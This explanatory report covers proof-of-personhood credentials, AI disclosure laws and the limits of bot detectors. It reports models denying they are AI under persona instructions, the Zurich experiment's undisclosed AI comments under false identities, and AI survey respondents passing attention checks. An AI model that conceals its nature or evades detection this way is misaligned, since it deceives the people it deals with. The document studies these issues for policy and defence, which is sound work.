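Privacy also makes a lost phone harder to deal with. If the issuer keeps no record of who holds which key, it can't tell which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, or credentials that expire quickly. If every credential lasted a month, a thief could use a stolen one for at most a month, and the owner would wait no longer than that for a new one.

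### What 200 credentials buy

The guarantee is simple arithmetic. At any one service,

attacker's accounts ≤ credentials obtained × accounts allowed per credential.

Suppose a spammer has enough computing power to run a million AI accounts on a forum but buys only 200 credentials. If the forum allows one account per credential, the spammer gets 200 accounts, however capable the AI is. At $30 each, 200 credentials cost $6,000, while a million would cost $30 million and require a million people willing to sell.

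In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US consultation on net neutrality, according to a figure that Adler and colleagues cite. If each credential had allowed only one comment, the people responsible would have needed nearly 18 million credentials, about as many as the number of people World has verified worldwide. But very few genuine commenters would have had a credential.

A cap of 200 accounts helps less when the numbers involved are small. In a poll with 300 genuine voters, 200 extra votes can easily decide the result. If each account can buy four tickets, a tout with 200 accounts can still buy 800.

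Credentials also give behavioural tests more posts from each account to examine, because an operator can no longer spread posts over an unlimited number of free accounts. An operator with 200 accounts has to post 500 times from each to publish 100,000 posts. If a post is as revealing as a reply to the Friday question, which had a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, a test that uses 500 independent posts can misclassify fewer than 1% of people and fewer than 1% of AIs. The operator also has to buy another credential each time the platform closes an account.

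All of this assumes an honest issuer. If an issuer's employee or a hacker secretly adds a million keys to the list, the spammer can have a million accounts. Outsiders may be able to count the keys on the list, but they can't tell whether each one belongs to a different person.

### Who is using the credential?

A valid proof shows that someone or something had access to the secret. Suppose a woman lets an AI agent operate her phone. The agent uses the same secret and the same program, so its proofs follow the same distribution as hers. The total variation distance between the two distributions is zero, so no detector could tell the proofs apart. Any evidence has to come from the rest of the session, such as the timing, clicks and words, and the limits on behavioural tests apply fully to that evidence.

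Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating app that bans AI agents from verified accounts. A member can sign up in person and then hand the conversations to an agent, and the app would have difficulty detecting this. They suggest that the app look for signs such as an account that is active at all hours. This is a behavioural test, and the agent can pass it by going offline at night.

People may also pass credentials to strangers. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services let one credential verify many accounts. Workers would verify accounts and hand them over to bots, much as paid solvers now do with CAPTCHAs. Adler and colleagues argue that strict limits on the number of accounts per credential make credentials scarcer and give people more reason to keep their only one.

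That argument is stronger for whole credentials than for single accounts. Somebody who has no interest in online dating loses little by selling their one place on a dating site, and could also sell their places on 50 other sites they never use. Since the pseudonyms are unlinkable, the sites can't detect that one person made all 51 sales. Anyone who wants to abuse a site can therefore buy accounts from the many people who don't use it.

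Similar markets already exist. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. They also report that criminals can buy photos of people holding up their passports to use in identity checks.

Small payments can persuade people to enrol, too. Torpey reports that in May 2025 Kenya's High Court found that World, then known as Worldcoin, had obtained consent by offering its cryptocurrency, WLD. The ruling did not address resale, but some people who gave a scan in return for tokens would presumably sell the resulting credential for more money.

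A thief who takes control of a phone can also use its credential. The theft may go unnoticed for longer because the issuer, to protect privacy, doesn't see where people use their credentials. The owner may find out only when they try to join a website and learn that they already have an account. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification works only if stolen identities can be found and cancelled.

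Cryptography can't detect coercion either. If a gang or a violent partner forces somebody to enrol and then keeps the phone, every proof from that phone is valid.

### Keeping the credential with its holder

One remedy is to bind the credential to a device such as a phone, which keeps the secret in a chip that never releases it. A buyer can't copy the secret, so they have to take the phone or pay the seller to operate it. This makes each credential more expensive, but someone who can profit from 200 accounts may well be able to afford 200 cheap phones.

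Hardware can also record approval of individual actions. FIDO Alliance's *YubiKey 5.8 ships hardware-backed authorization for AI agent workflows* describes a security key that signs an AI agent's action when a person approves it. It presents the signature as proof that "a specific, physically present human" agreed. But if the owner has given the key and its PIN to someone else, the signature can't show which of them approved the action. It also can't show that the person read what they were approving.

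Binding a credential to one device is inconvenient for people who lose or replace their phones. ForkLog's *World Unveils Major World ID Protocol Update for the AI Era* reports that World's latest design supports several keys and lets users recover access. Recovery may discourage sales, because buyers risk the seller taking the credential back. Adler and colleagues make a similar point about theft, but warn that if replacements are too easy to get, one person could end up with two working credentials.

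Another remedy is to check repeatedly that the holder is present. World ID for Zoom compares the face image from the Orb with a live selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears on the participant's video. World promotes it by citing the case of an employee at the engineering firm Arup, who transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. A swindler using a deepfake of somebody else should fail the comparison, since the face on the call wouldn't match the swindler's own Orb image.

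Torpey reports that one check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and that employers can extend this to 30 days. If there are no other checks in that time, the swindler could pass with their own face and then switch to a fake one. Shorter intervals would help against that, but not against a willing seller. If each check takes ten seconds, 200 sellers who each pass one check a day spend a total of about 33 minutes a day on them, and agents can run the accounts the rest of the time.

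A live check is also a behavioural test, so an AI that produces the right video at the right moment will pass. Adler and colleagues note that lifelike avatars can increasingly copy a pose on a video call. Matching the selfie to a signed image makes the task harder, because the AI has to imitate one particular face. Security then depends on whether an attacker can feed the app generated video instead of the camera's picture. A phone that reliably blocked this would be a strong defence, but it would work because of the hardware, not the person's behaviour.

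Issuers could repeat the check in person, perhaps by requiring another visit to an Orb or another pseudonym party. An AI can't attend, but a person who has sold their credential can attend and then give it back to the buyer.

If people can openly let agents act for them, they have one less reason to share credentials secretly. World's AgentKit, introduced in March 2026 (Biometric Update, *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*), lets agents carry proof that a real human is behind them (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). A shop could then serve agents but limit each person to two tickets, however many agents they send. An auction site could detect that five bidding agents belong to one buyer.

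Adler and colleagues expect agents without such proof to look suspicious, because anyone with a trustworthy agent has a reason to verify it. The argument works best when verification is easy and nearly everyone can get it. At present, an unverified agent may belong to someone who lives far from an Orb. People who want a dating match to believe they write their own messages also have a strong reason not to declare the agent.

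Services can hold credential owners responsible for what happens in their accounts. If an owner sells an account and the buyer sends spam, the owner would lose the right to use that site. This deters people who might want to use the site themselves, but not those who never wanted to. Suing the seller is harder because, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, a lawsuit needs an identifiable defendant, and a personhood credential alone doesn't identify anyone.

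### World ID in late 2026

World is trying to move beyond cryptocurrency enthusiasts and into ordinary services. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), a Ukrainian report on layoffs at World's developer, Tools for Humanity, says that Orbs had verified nearly 18 million people by April 2026, less than 2% of the billion the company originally aimed for. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to get everyday internet users to sign up.

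Larger published figures include people who have not had a scan. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* found that of 26.1 million World IDs in April 2025, only 12.35 million belonged to verified people. In February 2026, Biometric Update reported nearly 40 million app users and over 17 million verified humans. The World ID app became available in more than 150 countries in October, but its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

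Tinder users who have visited an Orb can get a badge on their profile, and World also integrates with Zoom and Docusign. The Zoom integration became generally available to business customers on 18 October 2026, and World is offering to put Orbs in those customers' offices. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes related tools for banks, including liveness checks and agent verification. According to Torpey, no named bank had signed up at the launch.

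With so few users, a badge is useful mainly when it is present. Suppose that AI runs half the profiles on a dating site, and that 2% of the real members have a badge but no AI profile does. A profile without a badge then has a 50.5% chance of being AI, barely above the 50% for all profiles. If the site required the badge, it would shut out 98% of its real members along with the AI profiles.

Regulators have restricted World in several places:

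| Place | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | The privacy commissioner told World to stop scanning |
| Bavaria | December 2024 | The data protection authority ordered erasure of iris codes |
| Kenya | May 2025 | The High Court ordered deletion of biometric data |
| Philippines | October 2025 | The privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order |
| Colombia | Late 2025 | The regulator ordered an immediate shutdown |
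| Spain | February 2026 | The data protection authority issued a formal warning |

Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong orders crypto project Worldcoin to halt operations in city* (2024) reports that World had scanned 8,302 people there. The city's privacy commissioner called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". The Philippine privacy commission decided that offering tokens amounted to "undue influence", which made people's consent invalid. BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH* adds that applicants had to take in a technical 29-page privacy notice just before the scan.

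Spain's warning came days before World planned to restart scanning in Barcelona. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* explains that the warning was not a fine or a finding that World had broken the law. World's competitors face similar scrutiny. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, reports that Yoti, a British company, withdrew its digital ID app from Spain in September 2026 after the same regulator fined it €950,000 over biometric data, and that an appeal could restore the app.

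The company disputes the criticisms. According to heise's *Data protection violation*, it argued in Colombia that the regulator had relied on outdated guidelines and technologies, that users confirm their consent several times and that nobody has to accept tokens. World also appealed against the Bavarian decision, according to Euronews (2024).

The Bavarian case shows a conflict between privacy and uniqueness. The order from BayLDA (2025), the state's data protection authority, covers iris codes that World kept to compare with those of new applicants. Without some record of earlier applicants, an issuer can't recognise someone who comes back. Suppose a man sells his credential, has his iris code erased and enrols again. There are then two valid credentials for one person unless the issuer cancels the first, and an issuer that kept no link between the code and the credential can't tell which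 one to cancel. Credentials that expire quickly would reduce the problem, but honest users would have to renew them more often.

World's privacy chief at the time, Damien Kieran, replied that the decision concerned an old process. Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator* gives Kieran's account of the new one, in which the company encrypts each iris code and splits it into three pieces. This protects people if an attacker steals one piece, but not if all the holders of the pieces cooperate. The pieces must still allow comparison with new applicants, so splitting the code doesn't remove the conflict between erasure and uniqueness.

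### Exclusion, surveillance and power

Adler and colleagues report that around 850 million people have no official identity document. If important services required a credential based on one, those people would lose access. Refugees may be unable to get papers or renew them. Biometric schemes can reach nearly everyone in principle, but accuracy may differ between groups, and applicants have to travel to a scanner. Adler and colleagues propose that services accept several kinds of credential and require one only for extra features. That would help people without credentials, but it would leave the basic service open to bots.

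Credentials also make mistakes by bot detectors more serious. Today, someone wrongly banned from a forum can usually open another account. If the forum bans the credential, that person can't come back. A detector with a false positive rate of 1%, applied to a million real members, would permanently exclude 10,000 people. A site that ties bans to credentials therefore needs a stricter threshold or a reliable way to appeal.

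Critics also worry that proof of personhood will make surveillance easier. The designers reply that a well-built credential reveals less than the alternatives, since many sites now ask for a phone number or a picture of a driving licence. The mathematics supports this, but only for the credential itself. Adler and colleagues warn that a dishonest website could trick users into uploading their ID by pretending that the credential needs renewing. People may also be afraid to speak freely if they don't understand or trust the system, even when it hides their names. An employee whose boss has put an Orb in the office may not feel free to refuse a scan.

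Issuers have power over anyone who needs a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, or keep the scanning hardware out of the country. A private issuer may have financial interests that differ from its users'. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports that World is funding its expansion by selling its WLD token. Pantera Capital led that sale, and is also among the first firms due to try World ID for Zoom. World cites its open-source code as a reason to trust it. Open code lets outsiders check the design, but they also need audits to check whether every key on the list belongs to a real person.

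Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that people who distrust one can use another, but this loosens the limit on accounts. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare their records, one person can open five accounts, and the spammer who bought 200 credentials might have needed only 40 sellers. Issuers could prevent this by checking applicants against each other's records, but people who chose one issuer to avoid another might not want them to.

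## Can a law make AI disclose that it is AI?

If an AI disclosed that it was an AI, nobody would need a detector or a credential to recognise it. Laws in the European Union, China and several US states now require some AI systems, or the people who use them, to disclose this. A company can usually comply with one line of text at the top of a chat. Catching a company that doesn't comply is much harder, because a conversation with an undisclosed AI can look just like a conversation with a person.

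### Who has to tell whom

| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers | Their AI interacts directly with people or generates content | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Deployers | They publish deepfakes or certain texts of public interest | The same |
| California, 2018 | Whoever uses the bot | Deceiving someone to make a sale or influence a vote | None in the law itself |
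| California, 2025 | Whoever offers a companion chatbot | A user could mistake it for a person | Damages, if an injured user sues |
| New York, 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots | The start of a conversation, and every three hours after that | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Utah, 2024 | Businesses dealing with consumers | The customer clearly asks | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| China, 2025 | Providers, platforms and people who post | AI-generated content | Set by other laws |

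The European law is the broadest. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, divides the duties between the provider, which makes an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a system talks to people, the provider must design it so that they learn it is an AI. The provider must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, such as a watermark. The deployer must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

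These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking duty. Four months is too short to build much of an enforcement record.

A provider doesn't have to disclose that a system is AI if this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot on a public helpdesk doesn't. One reason the Commission gives for this limit is that people find it increasingly hard to tell whether they are dealing with an AI. The exception therefore applies in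 fewer cases as AI gets better at imitating people.

AI agents have to disclose more than chatbots do. According to the European Commission, an agent that makes bookings or negotiates for someone should reveal both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If an employee uses an AI to draft replies, reviews them properly and sends them, the customer is dealing with a person and the employer has nothing to disclose. The deployer duties also exclude purely personal use, such as a private individual posting a deepfake on social media. Police may use undercover AI agents if the law authorises them.

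California's older law is much narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, but only if the aim is to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A prosecutor must therefore prove what the user intended. The law doesn't cover a bot that poses as a human on a dating site for neither purpose. *Business and Professions Code section 17940* (2018) defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not the result of a person, so an operator who writes some of the posts by hand could argue that the account isn't a bot.

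Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains that the law took effect in July 2019 and exempts the companies that run online platforms. Prosecutors have to seek penalties under the state's general unfair competition law, and there is little sign that they have done so against bots. The California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) would have widened the law and added civil penalties of $1,000 per violation, but a committee held the bill back that August, according to the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) page.

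Newer state laws focus on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. California's SB 243 requires anyone who offers one to notify users that it is an AI (O'Melveny, *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI*, 2025), and people harmed by a violation can sue (DLA Piper, 2025). Users of companion apps usually know they are talking to an AI, so these laws mostly remind them of that. They do little for someone who meets an AI on an ordinary dating site.

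China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, extend beyond AI providers to platforms and users. Providers must put a visible label on content that might mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label, and people who post AI content must declare it. If a platform finds neither a label nor a declaration but detects other traces of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI. That last step relies on a detector, so some human work will be wrongly marked.

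### Easy to obey, hard to police

The European Commission accepts as disclosure a banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" or a spoken statement at the start of a call. One prominent notice is usually enough, although a chatbot that gives health advice or talks to children may have to repeat it. A sentence in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant".

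The notice costs almost nothing to write, but it can reduce a company's sales. In a 2019 experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, a chatbot sold loans by telephone as well as skilled human salespeople did when customers didn't know it was a chatbot. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. The loss may be smaller now that customers are more used to AI. But an honest company can still lose business to a competitor that doesn't disclose, so it will want some assurance that the competitor might be caught.

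Behaviour alone often can't establish that someone broke a disclosure law. Anyone can see that a chat contains no disclosure, but this is a breach only if the other party was an AI. The best detector in *Inverse Turing Bench* got 77% of single conversations right, which is accurate enough to help decide whom to investigate but not to justify a fine. Detectors do far better on long finished texts, but even a correct verdict of "AI" doesn't identify who ran the account or show the intent that California's law requires.

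### What a missing label means

Suppose that 30 of a forum's 100 accounts are AI and that 80% of those comply with a labelling law. Then 24 accounts carry a label, and 6 of the 76 unlabelled accounts, or about 8%, are AI. Before the law, an account picked at random had a 30% chance of being AI, so a missing label is evidence that an account is human.

If a share p of all accounts is AI and a share c of those comply, the share of AI among unlabelled accounts is

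p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

How much a missing label is worth depends heavily on both numbers:

| AI accounts out of 100 | Share that comply | AI among unlabelled accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 18% |
| 30 | 80% | 8% |
| 30 | 95% | 2% |
| 90 | 80% | 64% |

In the last row, four in five AIs obey the law, but most unlabelled accounts are still AI because there are fewer people than AIs that disobey it.

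The six accounts that ignore the law are also unlikely to be a random sample of the thirty. People running romance scams have much more reason to hide that an account is AI than people running a shop's chatbot or a weather bot, so the unlabelled accounts will tend to be the ones that readers most need to know about.

A platform could try to find the six AIs with a detector. A detector with the 77% accuracy just mentioned, and equal error rates for people and AIs, would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about 16 of the 70 people. Using months of posts might greatly reduce these mistakes, but only if each account had posted enough.

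Labels may also make people trust unlabelled accounts too much. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with warnings on false news. People who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 36.2% of the false headlines without one. Those warnings were about truth rather than AI, so the size of the effect may differ, but people who see some accounts labelled "AI" could similarly assume that the unlabelled ones are human.

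Suppose that readers of the forum took half of its AI accounts for people before the law, and that they take 90% of unlabelled accounts for people after it. The number of AI accounts that pass as human falls from 15 to about 5, which is a large improvement. But the six accounts that ignore the law now fool readers 90% of the time instead of half the time, which makes scamming easier. A platform can limit this harm by wording its labels carefully, for instance by telling users that an account without a label is unverified.

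### Asking the AI

A user who sees no label can ask whether they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission expects AI systems to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks, and under Utah's law the duty to disclose depends on the user asking.

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer truthfully when asked if they are human. They put 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", to six models in text. They ran each model under 35 different system prompts (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model) and repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 trials per model.

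| Instructions to the model | Answers that admitted to being an AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost 100% for most models |
| Play a named person | Under 50% for most models |
| Play a named person and never break character | Lower still |
| Play a named person and never say you are an AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

Evasive answers counted as failures, so not every model that failed had claimed to be human. Some had, and one introduced itself as Sarah, a "totally normal, completely human friend".

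The second row is a concern for honest deployers as much as for regulators, because nobody had asked the model to lie. A company might give its support chatbot a name and an age to make it friendlier, and unintentionally cause it to deny being an AI. Gausen and colleagues also tried adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the instructions, but when another instruction told the model to hide that it was an AI, it admitted this less than 25% of the time.

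Of the two models that could also speak, GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in speech than in text, while a model from the voice company Hume was inconsistent in both. All the trials were in English and consisted of a single question and answer. The models are also well behind today's best. Newer ones may be more honest, which would make disclosure more likely, or may follow a deployer's instructions more faithfully, which would make it less likely.

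An admission is close to conclusive, since few people claim to be an AI, but a denial is much weaker evidence. Suppose half the strangers on a dating site are AIs, and that an AI admits it half the time when asked. A stranger who doesn't admit it still has a 33% chance of being an AI. If the operators have told their AIs to hide it, and only 1.5% admit it, that chance is 49.6%, barely below the 50% it was before the user asked.

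Gausen and colleagues propose that developers build honest disclosure into the model through training or output filters. A companion chatbot could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which is a question about its role, but it would have to tell the truth when asked whether it was human. They rejected the idea of a fixed phrase that would make any AI identify itself, partly because attackers would know exactly which input to train against.

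They argue that this kind of disclosure would be harder for a deployer to remove than a banner. That may become true of models available only through their provider. But in their own tests, one sentence suppressed disclosure in every text model, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can retrain it or delete the filter. The approach also doesn't help people who never think to ask, such as a parent who gets a call in a clone of their child's voice.

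### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the target's age, gender and politics from their posting history. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

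The experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it to the forum's moderators in March 2025, after they had finished. The moderators told the members in April. Reddit said it had already detected many of the accounts, but neither the moderators nor the members had uncovered the experiment in four months, even though the forum is full of people who read arguments closely. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

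Article 50 was not yet in force, and it might not have helped. The AI Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of researchers testing whether people can tell a talking AI from a human, who need not disclose the AI. The Zurich team also said that it had reviewed each comment before posting. If that review was thorough enough, the comments might count as messages from a person. California's bot law wouldn't have applied either, since the accounts weren't selling anything or trying to influence an election. The researchers did break the forum's rules and, in the view of many critics, the ethics of research on people who haven't consented, both of which can cover conduct that a disclosure law leaves out.

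Someone running the same operation for a government or a marketing firm would not have written to the moderators.

### Enforcement that starts from the company

An inspector can check whether a company uses AI by visiting it, so she doesn't have to judge from transcripts alone. If a helpdesk says its three employees answered 200,000 chats last month, she has reason to suspect that AI answered many of them.

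The 2026 amendment gave the EU's AI Office strong enforcement powers over companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and over AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office's officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. They can also order a company to preserve data and give access to its AI system, and they can bring in outside auditors. A company that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. National authorities supervise most other systems.

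Once an authority knows that a service uses AI, test conversations are an effective way to check whether the AI discloses itself. This is far easier than working out whether it is an AI. If a chatbot denies being an AI in 5% of the conversations where someone asks, an authority that asks in 100 independent tests has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one denial. The tests have to come from ordinary-looking accounts, because a dishonest company could otherwise make its chatbot disclose only to the authority.

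If an investigation starts from a suspicious message, a provider that keeps logs of what its model wrote can search them for the text and identify the customer who requested it. China's rules let a provider supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record of who the user was for at least six months. Logs of model output also contain a lot of innocent private conversation, which is a good reason to limit who may search them and how long companies keep them.

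Large operations leave other traces. Investigators with a court order can trace payments for the model, the servers and the phone numbers used to register accounts. Employees know what they have been asked to build, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches. A person who has sent money to a fictional fiancé may learn the truth only months later, but the AI Office has five years from the end of a continuing breach to impose a fine.

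A disclosure law can deter a company with assets in Europe even if the chance of being caught is low. If hiding that its chatbot is AI earns the company €1 million and the fine would be €15 million, hiding it loses money on average once the chance of a fine exceeds one in 15. The law is less likely to deter a swindler abroad who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, because no provider has a log of what the model wrote, no inspector will visit, and he is already ignoring the law against fraud.

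### Is disclosure worth requiring if some will evade it?

Critics can fairly say that disclosure laws put most of their burden on the people least likely to deceive anyone. Honest companies lose sales, their customers learn to ignore disclosure banners, and swindlers benefit because people now trust unlabelled accounts. Governments may also respond to evasion by making platforms use detectors to find unlabelled AI, and people who write in an unusual way would then have to prove that they are human.

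These are strong objections to treating a missing label as proof that someone is human, but weaker objections to the duty to disclose. Most AI that people meet comes from identifiable businesses with something to lose, and a law can change how those businesses behave even if there is no detector. Without a law, a company that disclosed voluntarily might lose sales as a result. The law also makes silence a kind of evidence, because a deployer who has written "never say you are an AI" into a system prompt will find it hard to convince a court that the omission was an accident.

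How well a disclosure law works depends largely on whom it binds. California's 2018 law applies only when someone deceives a buyer or a voter, and it requires proof of intent, so it does not cover most undisclosed AI. A duty on providers would change how a system behaves before any deployer uses it. If models disclosed that they were AI by default, even while playing a character, a friendly support chatbot with a name and an age would no longer mislead people by accident. A determined operator could still remove the disclosure, but would have to do so on purpose and would leave a record in the instructions, the code or the provider's logs.

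## What should bot-detection policy aim at if detectors must sometimes fail?

Some operators will ignore disclosure laws, so platforms still have to decide what to do about accounts they only suspect of being AI. A sensible response depends on how often the suspicion is correct and how badly a mistake would harm the person affected. Platforms can prevent many harms more effectively by limiting what any account can do than by trying to work out which accounts are AI.

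### What a flag is worth

Imagine a platform with a million accounts, 5% of them AI, and two detectors that it could run on all of them.

| Detector | AI accounts flagged | People flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection rate, 1% false positive rate | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 60% detection rate, 5% false positive rate | 30,000 | 47,500 | 39% |

The second detector may be well built even though its advantage is 0.55 and the first detector's is 0.94. A detector's advantage cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between AI accounts and people. If AI accounts came to resemble people so closely that TV fell to about 0.66, nobody could build the first detector, and the second might be about as good as any.

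The platform could make the second detector stricter. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread for human and AI accounts, a false positive rate of 0.1% would cut the wrong flags to 950 and make 86% of flags correct. But the detector would then miss 88% of the AI accounts.

Whether 83% is good enough depends on what the platform does next. Let p be the probability that a flagged account is AI, B the harm that acting prevents if it is, and C the cost to a person if it isn't. Acting does more good than harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

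p > C / (B + C).

Suppose an AI account does $5 of damage, and wrongly closing a person's account costs that person $45. Closing flagged accounts then makes sense only when p, the probability that a flagged account is an AI, is above 90%, so neither detector's flags justify it. Asking for a code sent by text message might cost a person 10 cents' worth of annoyance. Even if the code stops only one AI in ten, it prevents an average of 50 cents of damage per AI account, so it is worthwhile when p is above 17%, as it is for flags from either detector.

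### People differ

The false positive rates in the table are averages, and some people are much more likely to be wrongly flagged. Schnell points out that human writing has no standard distribution. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth revision and a scientist writing carefully in a second language all write differently.

In Liang's 2023 experiment with 91 essays by non-native speakers, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays as AI-generated, and at least one detector flagged 89. Several early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary, which makes their text easier to predict. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false positive rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6%, so the detectors were more likely to classify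 the essays as human after an AI had edited them.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, from March 2026, argues that better engineering can't solve this problem. The argument applies the limit on a detector's advantage to one group of writers at a time:

group's false positive rate ≥ detection rate − TV,

where TV is now the distance between that group's writing and the AI's. If a group is at a distance of 0.3, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least half of the group's essays.

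The paper derives similar limits for individuals. Suppose that 10% of students each write within 0.05 of the AI. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest essays, or 750 if 10,000 students submit one each. If the university insists that no student face more than a 1% risk of being wrongly flagged, and the student closest to the AI is 0.05 away, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

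These inequalities are correct, but nobody has measured the distances they depend on. The paper suggests that individual distances below 0.1 are plausible, because estimates for human writing as a whole were 0.2 to 0.4 and the closest students must be closer than that, but this doesn't follow. If 100 students each have one style, and an AI picks one of those styles at random for each essay, the students as a group are indistinguishable from the AI, but each student is at a distance of 0.99 from it. A detector that knows nothing about the student would be useless, but a teacher with the student's earlier essays could catch 99% of the AI's essays. The paper does recommend building such writing profiles.

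There is also evidence that detectors needn't be unfair. Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays written in a graduate admissions exam and found no sign that these put non-native writers at a disadvantage. The detector that Desai and colleagues tested in 2026 caught 97% of AI texts and flagged one of 9,687 human documents. Allowing for sampling error, the paper's inequality implies that fewer than one in 1,000 of the writers in that collection were within 0.05 of the AI. But a short summary of a set article leaves writers less room to differ from an AI, or from one another, so these results may not apply in every classroom.

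A university can measure its own false positive rates. The paper proposes collecting work known to be human-written from each group of students, running the detector on it, and reporting the errors separately for each group and type of assignment. This takes many essays, because a detector that flags none of 100 essays from one group could still have a true false positive rate of 3% for that group. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 essays without a false flag.

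The paper proposes using a detector only for the groups and tasks for which it passes the audit. That protects students in the other groups, but lets them use AI without risk of detection. Website operators would find this restriction even harder to apply, since they can't rely on strangers to report their first language truthfully.

### When a person and an AI share the work

Some work has no correct label. Suppose a woman writes a complaint in Korean and an AI translates it into English. The complaint is still hers, although the AI chose the English words. A more accurate detector wouldn't help, because nobody has decided whether such a text should count as human or AI. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* concedes that the detection problem may be partly ill-posed in such cases.

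Actions can also be partly human and partly AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes some participants in online studies who get some help from an AI and others who hand the whole study to an agent, with no clear cutoff between the two. Many agents let their owner take over briefly to solve a CAPTCHA, so a correct solution doesn't show whether the owner or the agent answers the next 40 questions.

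A service therefore has to decide which act it objects to before it can choose a test. A language exam has good reason to ban translation, but a complaints page doesn't. Rules about acts can also be easier to check. For example, a study can forbid pasting into its answer boxes and record every paste. That rule would catch some honest people who draft their answers elsewhere, and an agent could get round it by typing.

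### Surveys: a case where being human matters

Online surveys usually pay people a small sum for their answers, and an AI's answers are worthless to someone who wants to know what people think. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed nearly all the attention checks it was given. Attention checks are questions with an obvious right answer, which researchers include to catch people who click without reading.

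*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* observes that researchers designed the checks used in these studies to catch inattentive people, not an opponent that adapts. If a capable AI passes more often than people do, the checks can even increase the share of respondents that are AI. For example, if 5% of respondents are AI, and 99% of the AIs pass but only 90% of the people do, discarding everyone who fails raises the AI share to 5.5%.

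A few fake answers can change a close poll result. If 1,000 people split 510 to 490, adding 21 AI respondents who all back the trailing side reverses the lead. The survey firm Verasight notes in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) that AI agents answer substantive questions differently from people. In principle that difference could expose them, but a pollster can't use it without already knowing what people think.

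Westwood showed that an AI can pass as human, not that many respondents are AIs. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood's paper and two later ones overstate the case and conflate separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One author of the reply works for Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies, and another used to advise it. They therefore have a stake in the matter, though that doesn't make them wrong.

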